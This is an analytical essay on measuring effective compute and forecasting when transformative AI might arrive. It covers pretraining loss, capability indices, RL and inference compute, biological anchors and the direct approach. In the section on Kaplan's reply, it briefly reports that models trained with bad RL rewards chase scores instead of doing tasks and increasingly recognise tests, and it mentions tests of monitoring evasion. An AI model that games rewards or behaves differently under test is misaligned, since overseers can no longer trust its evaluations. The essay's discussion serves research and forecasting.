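Researchers usually find better methods by training models with and without a change, so algorithmic progress itself uses compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the compute for the published experiments behind 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments behind the transformer took $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, about a millionth of what Meta later used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. Nine innovations took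 almost no compute, because they only made the same calculation run faster. For the others, the compute per innovation has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If that continues, a typical innovation will take $10^{24}$ FLOP by 2028.

About half of the innovations needed no more compute than the training of GPT-2, but Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each method. He left out failed ideas and later tests at larger scale, which may well take more compute than the original work. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described how many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

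Researchers can also miss a good idea when their experiments are small. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded from fairly small models that developers should increase model size much faster than training data. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this two years later. The mistake had little effect at small scale, and finding it took a great deal of compute.

Growth in compute supports algorithmic progress by allowing more experiments and making scale-dependent methods more valuable. If the supply of chips grew more slowly, algorithmic progress would probably slow too, so a forecaster who lowered only the growth of compute would still overestimate progress. Smaller final training runs would not necessarily slow algorithmic progress, because they leave more chips for experiments. Researchers would also adapt to a chip shortage. Barnett expects them to run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas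 sooner and look for methods that need less compute to develop.

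## Effective compute and how it is measured

Effective compute puts larger training runs and better methods into one number. It is a model's training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a chosen base year:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = C \times k$$

C is the FLOP the developer used, and k is how many times as much compute the base year's methods would have needed to produce an equally good model. In the base year, k is 1. Economists similarly state wages from different years in one year's prices.

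This example uses 2023 as the base year. GPT-4, released that March, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. A spring 2026 model trained on $10^{26}$ FLOP, a level most of Anthropic's releases that year stayed below, used five times as much. If methods improved threefold each year, k is 27 and the newer model has an effective compute of $2.7 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, 135 times GPT-4's. If they improved tenfold each year, k is 1,000 and the ratio is 5,000. Both rates are plausible for recent years, so the multiplier usually adds more error than the operation count.

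In the standard calculation, training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Orders of magnitude add, and 0.70 plus 0.48 makes 1.18 a year. At that rate effective compute doubles every three months and grows about 760,000-fold in five years. Other combinations give quite different speeds:

| Growth in training compute per year | Gain from methods per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
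|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 1.18 | 2.6 |
| 5 times | 10 times | 50 times | 1.70 | 1.8 |
| 2.5 times | 3 times | 7.5 times | 0.88 | 3.4 |
| 2.5 times | 10 times | 25 times | 1.40 | 2.1 |
| None | 3 times | 3 times | 0.48 | 6.3 |
| None | 10 times | 10 times | 1.00 | 3.0 |

The table treats the two rates as independent, which is a simplification.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a higher growth figure, more than 30-fold a year. They multiply the growth in training compute by the gain in training efficiency, then by about three for post-training improvements, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason in steps. This assumes that post-training gains multiply in full with the others and that each is worth a fixed amount of training compute, whatever the task. The first assumption is doubtful, because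 the combined gain in the ablation experiments on pretraining methods was much smaller than the product of the separate gains. Anson Ho's estimate that methods improve tenfold a year already includes post-training, so a forecaster who starts from that figure and multiplies by another three would count post-training twice.

Nobody can measure effective compute directly. To find k for a current model, a developer would have to train larger and larger models with the methods of 2023 until one of them matched it, and the last run might need thousands of times GPT-4's compute. Forecasters work backwards instead. They choose a measure of performance and estimate the curve f that relates it to compute when methods stay fixed. Then they find the point on that curve where performance equals the new model's:

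$$C_{\text{eff}} = f^{-1}(\text{performance})$$

Estimates of effective compute depend on the measure used. Pretraining loss and benchmark indices now rank some of the best-known models differently, so the model with more effective compute by one measure can have less by the other.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He proposed that developers use loss to compare their models and to set shared limits on development. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code. In a conversation about GPT-4.5 that Lockwood quotes, OpenAI staff say they trust this test because the code isn't public, so a model can't have memorised it.

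| Base model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

Small differences in loss accumulate over a text. A loss that is lower by 0.15 per token makes a 100-token passage $e^{15}$ (about 3 million) times as probable.

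Pachocki argues from a simplified picture of AI development in which a developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it, and then uses prompting, fine-tuning or RL to draw out the model's latent abilities. On this view, new and unexpected abilities come from pretraining, so a measure of pretraining should give the best warning of them. He also argues that loss stays useful longer than benchmarks do. The tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were nearly useless by the time of GPT-4, while OpenAI has tracked loss throughout.

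Pachocki's main example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and they began to produce groundbreaking solutions when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks a similar jump could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. He acknowledges that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account but doubts that it shows cause and effect. Most things about OpenAI's models were improving at the same time, so any of them would correlate with the jump in mathematics. A better test would apply the same RL training to base models with different losses and then give them the same open problems.

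### From loss to effective compute

Converting these losses into effective compute requires the curve relating loss to compute, which OpenAI hasn't published. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the data as evidence that pretraining still brings gains, but wanted to see the same graph with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

One can try to borrow a curve. In the refitted version of the Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss above the floor E shrinks in proportion to compute to the power −0.178. If loss on OpenAI's code behaves the same way, the step from GPT-4 to the mathematics model multiplied effective compute by

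$$\left(\frac{0.91 - E}{0.76 - E}\right)^{5.6}$$

Pachocki acknowledges that the floor is unknown, and the factor depends heavily on it. A floor of 0.3 gives a factor of 5, 0.5 gives 13, and 0.65 gives about 120.

GPT-4.5 can also be used to calibrate the scale. It used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and its loss of 0.876 is 0.034 lower than GPT-4's. If every further tenfold increase lowered the loss by the same amount, the full fall of 0.15 would take 4.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 26,000. This roughly matches the factor of 13,000 from three and a half years of growth at the standard rate of 15 times a year. But the agreement may be luck, because the estimate depends on a small difference between two rounded numbers.

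It also assumes that the losses are in the same units, and they may not be. Loss is an average per token, and OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published series doesn't correct for this. If the newer system splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss in the new units would be 0.96. The tenfold increase in compute would then have lowered loss by 0.08, and the factor of 26,000 would fall to about 260.

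So the same two losses could mean that effective compute grew by almost any factor from 5 to more than 10,000. A lower loss is good evidence that one base model is better than another, but researchers can't yet convert the improvement into an amount of compute.

Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Microsoft could do this for one model, MAI-2 Base, because OpenAI let it use the same test text and the two companies split text into tokens in the same way. MAI-2 Base's loss is 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies that split text differently could report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. They would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

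The shape of OpenAI's curve is informative even without units. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. It then fell steeply during 2026. OpenAI attributes most of that fall to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI automating the work. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape could be an artefact of the measurement, and the amount of test text is small.

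Points on such a curve may also not be separate training runs. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, infers from the published curves that both OpenAI and Anthropic often continue the pretraining of an existing model. If a new release with a lower loss was trained this way, its effective compute should include both the older model's compute and the compute used to continue its pretraining.

OpenAI's models got much better from early 2023 to late 2025, but judged by loss alone, they would seem to have improved little. Most of the improvement must therefore have come after pretraining.

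### Capability indices

A benchmark index, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), measures the finished model, including everything it gained from post-training. A simple average of scores wouldn't work for comparing models from 2022 with those from 2026, because the early models fail the new tests completely and the new models get nearly everything right on the old ones.

The ECI solves this with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index of mathematics benchmarks. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

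$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance of success. If a is 1, the chance rises to 73 percent when ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, and to 88 percent when it exceeds difficulty by two.

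A program then searches for the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit the known results. Not every model has to take every test. If an old model took easy and medium tests and a new one took medium and hard tests, the medium tests link the two. The links are weaker where few models took both kinds of test.

The units are arbitrary. On the mathematics index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to make the scores comparable with the ECI. A score of 150 doesn't mean a model is 15 percent more able than one at 130, and the steps from 130 to 140 and from 140 to 150 may not be equally hard.

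According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Another Epoch AI analysis puts the acceleration in April 2024, five months before those models came out, so the date is approximate. METR's time horizons also began growing faster.

Epoch AI tested the acceleration by fitting eight types of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

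The three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where developers can apply RL most easily because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, based on machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training hasn't focused on that kind of setting. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change harder to detect.

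Converting ECI points into effective compute requires knowing how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds when methods stay fixed. If the 6 points a year for models without reasoning reflect the standard 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, 14 points a year would mean roughly 550-fold growth. Training compute grew at most fivefold a year, so methods would have had to improve more than a hundredfold a year, far above most estimates of algorithmic progress. More plausibly, reasoning models also gain from the compute they use while answering, which this calculation leaves out.

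### Kaplan's reply to OpenAI

Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by comparing the loss of several models with their AECI scores. Anthropic built this index by adapting Epoch AI's software and adding its own benchmarks, and it draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public tests, so AECI and ECI scores aren't directly comparable. The two scores are still within about two points of each other for o1 and o3.

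Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the main figures, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the same losses model by model:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score | Reasons at length before answering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, which suggests that they share a base model or have very similar ones, but their ECI scores differ by 22 points. Models without reasoning improve by 6 points a year on the ECI, so a gain that large would have taken them more than three and a half years. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

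GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but only the third-highest score. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 is more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A good base model will be fairly capable after ordinary post-training, and RL can raise its abilities further by an amount that can't be inferred from its loss.

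All of this is consistent with Pachocki's data, and he already conceded in his essay that reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing loss. His claim about pretraining also holds when later training is similar. For example, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 reasons at length, and the one with the lower loss scores ten points higher. Kaplan himself calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

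They disagree about whether loss should be the basis for a limit. Kaplan argues that developers could easily game it, and that a cap on pretraining would push them towards smaller base models with more RL. Badly designed RL rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing the task. In Anthropic's tests, larger models also behaved somewhat better, with automated misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warns that this comparison is hard to interpret because models have become better at recognising tests. He would combine several measures, including a capability index taken after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research over time.

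Kaplan's figures are a bigger problem for measuring effective compute than for Pachocki's proposal. GPT-4.5 has more effective compute than o3 when measured by loss, but less when measured by AECI. Because the two measures put the models in opposite orders, no choice of base year or growth rate can reconcile them.

### Three kinds of spending

A model's performance now depends on at least three amounts of compute: what the developer spends on pretraining (P), what it spends on RL (R), and what the user spends on inference (I). A rough model, reasonable over a limited range, is that performance on a task rises with the logarithm of each:

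$$\text{performance} = p \log P + r \log R + i \log I$$

The coefficients p, r and i measure how much a tenfold increase in each kind of compute adds. The ratio i/p is the number of orders of magnitude of pretraining compute that one order of magnitude of inference compute can replace. One could combine P, R and I into a single measure of effective compute if the three coefficients kept the same proportions for every task, but the evidence suggests that the proportions vary between tasks.

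The UK AI Security Institute measured the effect of inference compute in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). It tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours. Performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent.

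With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A 59 percent gain from extra inference would take Opus 4.6 to nearly 16 steps, an increase equal to about 13 months of progress from new models at the average pace. The same percentage gain would give GPT-4o only one more step. Extra inference was therefore worth much more to a model that was already good, so its value can't be expressed as a fixed exchange rate.

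The exchange rate also depends on the task. More tokens help in a long attack because the model has many chances to try something, see the result and correct itself. If a question asks for an obscure fact the model never learned, the model has nothing to reason from, and more pretraining is likely to help more than longer reasoning. Between these extremes, the rate depends on how easily the model can check its own progress.

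RL compute produces less information per operation as tasks get longer. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token, whereas in the simplest form of RL it learns only whether a whole attempt succeeded. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses METR's tests of o3 to show how long these attempts have become. The model could use about 16 million tokens per task, counting input and output, and succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human about an hour and a half. The article's guess is that around 1 million of these tokens were output.

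Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one. An attempt at a task that takes 1 million tokens therefore uses as much compute as pretraining on about 330,000 tokens, and a right-or-wrong grade at the end provides at most one bit of information. That bit can be very useful because it concerns exactly the ability the developer wants. But a developer who moves from ten-minute tasks to ten-hour ones shouldn't expect the same gain from each unit of RL compute. Partial grades for intermediate steps would help where someone can define them.

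A developer pays for training once, but someone must pay for inference on every task. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, processing 16 million tokens takes up to $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, so about 3 million such tasks would use as much compute as pretraining. A high score that depends on a huge token budget shows what the model can do, but not that it can do the work cheaply or for many people at once.

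A trained model scores higher on a benchmark when it is given a larger token budget, even though its training compute is unchanged. A forecaster who infers effective compute from the higher score will wrongly attribute the gain to a better training run. Fixing the token budget avoids this error, but the choice of budget then affects which models look best.

### When a single number still works

Effective compute is still useful for comparing base models from one developer, measured on the same text and in the same units. It also works reasonably well for finished models with similar post-training and similar amounts of inference. These conditions roughly held from GPT-3 to GPT-4, when post-training was short and models answered without much reasoning, but they don't hold between GPT-4.5 and o3.

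Some of this problem disappears over long periods. If developers increased pretraining, RL and inference compute together at steady rates, performance would follow one smooth trend, and it would hardly matter which input a forecaster used to label it. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, even a tenfold error shifts a forecast by only about ten months, which is tolerable when the possible dates span decades. But the balance among the three inputs has changed quickly since 2024. A trend fitted to data from before the change underestimates the progress that followed, and one fitted only to later data may include a one-time gain from building up RL.

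RL compute has grown rapidly, but once RL takes up a large share of the training budget, its compute can't grow much faster than the budget itself. This is a reason to expect benchmark indices to rise more slowly, though they haven't slowed yet. The best released model's score on AECI rose from 149 with o3 in April 2025 to 179.4 with Fable 5.2 by November 2026, or about 19 points a year. Pretraining loss also fell quickly again for part of that period, so RL alone can't explain the gain.

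For forecasts from 2026 onwards, effective compute is most defensible as a measure of the base model, with separate assumptions for RL and the inference budget. If a forecaster needs a single growth rate, a factor of 15 a year is reasonable for the years up to mid-2025. The growth of training compute and the gain from methods since then are both uncertain, so a range of about 7 to 50 times a year is better than a point estimate.

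## How much compute transformative AI might need

To predict when transformative AI will arrive from growth in effective compute, a forecaster must also estimate the training requirement, the amount of effective compute that would be enough to train it. Nobody has trained such a system, so every estimate extrapolates from something else. Of the two best-known methods, one starts from the human brain and the other from the scaling law for language models.

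The compute needed for transformative AI depends on what the system has to do. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, set the threshold at a model whose many running copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, published on Cold Takes, her colleague Holden Karnofsky set it at AI that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy set a higher threshold, AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a professional.

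Cotra and Davidson both state the compute requirement in terms of 2020 methods. Davidson defines it as the amount that would have let experts in 2020 train the system if they had suddenly received that compute and had two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. His median estimate is $10^{36}$ FLOP.

### Biological anchors

Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of computation can produce general intelligence, and tried to estimate that amount. Her central estimate of the brain's speed is $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. At that speed, a brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations in its first billion seconds, or about 32 years. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide to Cotra's report, gives $10^{28}$ FLOP as the median for this "lifetime anchor". Cotra set the median 10,000 times higher than the brain's total partly because human inventions are usually less efficient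 than their natural counterparts.

At the other extreme, the evolution anchor assumes that a developer would have to repeat evolution's whole search, so it counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra supposed that about $10^{21}$ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the brainpower of a nematode, a tiny worm. The median estimate is $10^{41}$ FLOP, which works out to a few thousand operations a second per animal over roughly a billion years.

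Cotra gave most of the weight to anchors that use only the brain's speed. She supposed that a transformative model would need about ten times that speed, or $10^{16}$ FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which the model handles as much data as a person does in one second. For text, that is three or four words. The usual ratio of parameters to operations in neural networks then gives the model's size, and a scaling law gives the number of data points needed to train it. The requirement is

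$$C = F \times H \times D$$

F is the FLOP per subjective second and D is the number of data points. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. For predicting text, H is about one second, because every word provides feedback. If a model runs a business and only the annual profit shows how well it did, H is about 30 million seconds.

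Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty, so she divided the possible horizons into three ranges. The middle of the medium range is about nine hours. With her median of 22 trillion data points, the formula gives $7 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP, which is within a factor of five of the anchor's median.

Under the genome anchor, the model also runs at the brain's computing speed, but it has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, fewer than a billion. Each data point covers years because evolutionary feedback on a genome comes only from how an animal's life turns out.

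| Anchor | What sets the compute | Median (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | Few parameters, feedback over years | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
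| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| None | All the anchors are much too low | | 10% |

Half the anchors' combined probability lies below roughly $10^{35}$ FLOP. Cotra combined this distribution with forecasts of cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms, and estimated an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100.

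Those dates now look late, mainly because Cotra underestimated growth in effective compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, compares her assumptions with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, based mostly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, but the later estimate is 3 times. Combined with growth in physical compute, this meant effective compute grew 10.7 times a year instead of the 3.6 she expected. Her late dates are therefore not evidence that she overestimated the compute required.

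### Objections to brain-based estimates

The best-known critic is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projected strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argues that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that knowing how much the brain uses is little help in estimating how much a program needs. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody should have expected AI in the year when computers could first draw 20 watts. He thinks the compute needed depends on how well people understand the problem, and that a new kind of method could change it by far more than trends in algorithmic efficiency suggest.

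Defenders of the report replied that Cotra was estimating a rough latest date for AI. Training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to build AI, they argued, so better ideas could only bring it sooner than the date when such training becomes affordable. Yudkowsky doubted that the estimate was safe even as a bound, because people who don't understand a problem can waste enormous amounts of compute on it. He also noted that Cotra's approach would take about ten trillion times the computation of a single brain, which earlier forecasters had used as their basis. The brain doesn't constrain an estimate much if brain-based estimates can differ by that much.

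This objection is strong against any single anchor but weaker against the whole distribution, which reflects a good deal of uncertainty because its lowest and highest medians are 13 orders of magnitude apart. Yudkowsky also expected AI sooner than Cotra did. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he had given even odds on 2030 in a bet, though not entirely seriously. As the later retrospective notes, the new paradigm he thought might overtake the forecast had not appeared by early 2026. However, his view that a median around 2050 was too late has held up well.

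### Cotra's first revision

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent and moved her median to 2040. Most of the change came from lowering her threshold for what a transformative model must be able to do. She had previously pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She now thought that automating most of machine-learning research would be enough, because the resulting AI researchers would soon develop the remaining capabilities.

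A lower threshold also allows a shorter horizon. Cotra had expected that a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills as quickly as people do, and that developers would have to train this ability on long episodes, each containing a whole skill to master. AI research often doesn't require this ability, since code and small experiments give quick feedback. She therefore added an anchor for simply scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second. Her short-horizon anchor had averaged 32 seconds, so by the formula above this change cuts the compute requirement about thirtyfold.

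Cotra had assumed that the data needed to train a model grows with its number of parameters to the power 0.8. Under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, it grows in direct proportion, so a brain-sized model needs more data and more compute. Some readers objected that discovering a better way to train models can't make AI harder to build. The disagreement is about whether to hold a transformative model's size or its loss constant. The new law raises the compute needed to train a model of a given size but lowers the compute needed to reach a given loss.

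Holding loss constant makes more sense, and a comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives a biological reason. An animal can double its training data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast. Evolution may therefore have made brains larger than a developer with plenty of data would choose, and a smaller model trained on more data might match them. Another commenter replied that larger networks learn faster from the same data, and that this speed may be most of what distinguishes human intelligence. That reply matters most for new jobs that AI has to learn from a few examples.

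### The direct approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used a scaling law, rather than a comparison with the brain, to estimate the compute at which an expert can't reliably tell a model's work from a person's. They offered this "direct approach" as an alternative to Cotra's distribution, which they criticized for covering more than 20 orders of magnitude and making no testable predictions about intermediate milestones. (This is Matthew Barnett; the 2025 study of the compute behind new algorithms is by Peter Barnett.)

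Barnett and Besiroglu's method relies on the principle that indistinguishability implies competence. Suppose a grandmaster judging chess games needs to see 250 moves, on average, to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's. Nearly all games are shorter than that, so the program must be at least about as good as a grandmaster. If it made weaker moves, the judge could use them to identify it. For transformative AI, they chose scientific papers instead of chess games.

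The calculation starts with L − E, the part of a model's loss above the floor. If E is the true unpredictability of human text, L − E is also the average evidence that each token of human text gives an ideal judge that a person wrote it. Mathematicians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A judge who starts with even odds and wants to be 90 percent sure needs the evidence to add up to ln 9, or about 2.2. One time in ten the evidence leads to the wrong conclusion, which lowers the average total to 1.76. People are also worse than an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiplied the number of tokens by a slowdown factor S:

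$$k \approx \frac{1.76\,S}{L - E}$$

Here k is the number of tokens a human expert needs to identify the model from its text. Under the corrected Hoffmann formula, a model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP has a loss 0.063 above the floor. An ideal judge would identify this model after 28 tokens. An expert with a slowdown factor of 53, the median guess in a poll at Epoch AI, would need about 1,500 tokens, or two to three pages.

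The median answer in the same poll was that a transformative model must pass as human over about 21,000 tokens. The average scientific paper has about 5,600. To pass as human over 21,000 tokens, a model must have a loss within 0.0044 of the floor, which takes about $3 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP with 2022 methods.

The original coefficients, which Barnett and Besiroglu used, would give about $10^{35}$. Correcting the scaling law, which Besiroglu himself helped to do a year later, therefore lowers the requirement by about two and a half orders of magnitude. The other inputs matter even more:

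| Length the model must sustain | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 53 | Slowdown of 290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 tokens | $2 \times 10^{33}$ | $2 \times 10^{29}$ | $10^{25}$ |
| 21,000 tokens | $3 \times 10^{36}$ | $3 \times 10^{32}$ | $2 \times 10^{28}$ |
| 222,000 tokens | $2 \times 10^{42}$ | $2 \times 10^{38}$ | $10^{34}$ |

These values of the slowdown and the length are all within or at the edge of what Epoch AI's staff considered likely, yet the results span 17 orders of magnitude. That is not much narrower than the range Barnett and Besiroglu criticised in Cotra's work. The formula magnifies errors because each doubling of the required length multiplies the compute by 49.

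The direct approach has the advantage that researchers can measure some of its inputs. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90 percent sure whether a person or a model wrote it. Comparing the results with an ideal judge's would give the slowdown factor. Researchers could also test the method on games by comparing the compute it predicts for chess or Go with the amount developers needed.

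### Why the result is an upper bound

A model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person. The best Go programs, for example, are easy to tell from human players because they play better. A developer who wants useful scientific work can likewise train directly for correct results, without copying the habits of human authors. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, describes the result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional mainly on scaling laws continuing to hold.

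Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* adjusts the bound to get the central estimate that a forecast needs. It multiplies the bound's distance above $10^{25}$ FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths, a fraction chosen by judgement. A bound of $10^{32}$ FLOP becomes an estimate of $10^{30}$, and $10^{39}$ becomes $10^{35}$. The unadjusted distribution gave some probability that transformative AI had already arrived, so the model also corrects for the fact that training runs of about $10^{25}$ FLOP had not produced it.

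Matthew Barnett's *A proposed method for forecasting AI* (2023) gave a central range of $10^{30}$ to $10^{35}$ FLOP for transformative AI using 2022 methods, with $10^{40}$ as a reasonable hard upper bound. Barnett thought the framework would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, but expected it to beat the alternatives. Because the original distribution was an upper bound, he later lowered it, giving a median of about $10^{32}$ FLOP in 2023 terms and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude.

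### Text prediction as the target

Several readers of Barnett's post objected that predicting text is the wrong target. One argued that E is only the lowest loss a particular kind of model can reach on particular data, so it may not equal the true unpredictability of language. Barnett agreed that limits such as a short context could make the two differ, but thought they would converge for a sufficiently flexible model. The same reader noted that language models already predict the next token much better than people do. That is true but doesn't affect the method, which depends on how well people can recognise a model's output.

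A more serious objection is that a model that matches the existing literature might only restate what is known, while an important new paper goes beyond all earlier papers. Barnett replied that he was measuring how hard it is to train a model to reason reliably over a long text, and that models of the time could already write new poems. Poems were weak evidence of originality, but the original proofs that AI models produced in 2026 are much stronger evidence, at least for mathematics.

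Other readers pointed out that science requires observing the world as well as reading about it. Barnett accepted this, saying that his method estimates when AI could reason at a human level. That such reasoning would lead to economic impact is a separate assumption, which he also found questionable. Data quality is another weakness of the method. If a developer has already used all the scientific papers and adds more ordinary web pages, the overall loss could keep falling without the model getting better at science.

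Barnett and Besiroglu's direct approach also assigns the same ability to any two models with the same pretraining loss. This is a growing problem as developers use more RL, because RL and longer reasoning can make a model much more capable without lowering that loss. The approach still gives an upper bound on the compute needed, but a looser one.

### The remaining gap

The remaining gap is the requirement divided by the effective compute of today's largest run. Both have to use the same base year. Grok 4, the largest known run in mid-2025, took $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If methods had improved threefold a year for the five years since mid-2020, each operation was worth $3^5$, or 243, operations with the methods of 2020:

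$$5 \times 10^{26} \times 243 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29}$$

Davidson's median requirement of $10^{36}$ is about 8 million times larger, a gap of 6.9 orders of magnitude. At the standard growth rate of 15 times a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude, effective compute would close that gap in 5.9 years, reaching the requirement in 2031. The median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor, $10^{32}$, is only about 820 times larger, and effective compute would reach it around the start of 2028. Each order of magnitude of error in the requirement moves the date by about ten months.

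| Requirement (2020 terms) | Remaining gap in mid-2025 | Reached at 7 times a year | Reached at 15 times a year | Reached at 50 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{32}$ | 820 | Late 2028 | Start of 2028 | Early 2027 |
| $10^{34}$ | 82,000 | Spring 2031 | Late 2029 | Spring 2028 |
| $10^{36}$ | 8.2 million | Late 2033 | Spring 2031 | Mid-2029 |
| $10^{41}$ | 820 billion | 2039 | 2035 | 2032 |

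This calculation illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast. It assumes that the growth rate stays constant for years, which the supply of chips probably won't allow. To reach $10^{36}$ in 2031 on the standard assumptions, a developer would need a single training run of about $6 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, about 30 times as large as the run Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. The growth rate also leaves out any acceleration from AI helping with AI research, which forecasting models with feedback include.

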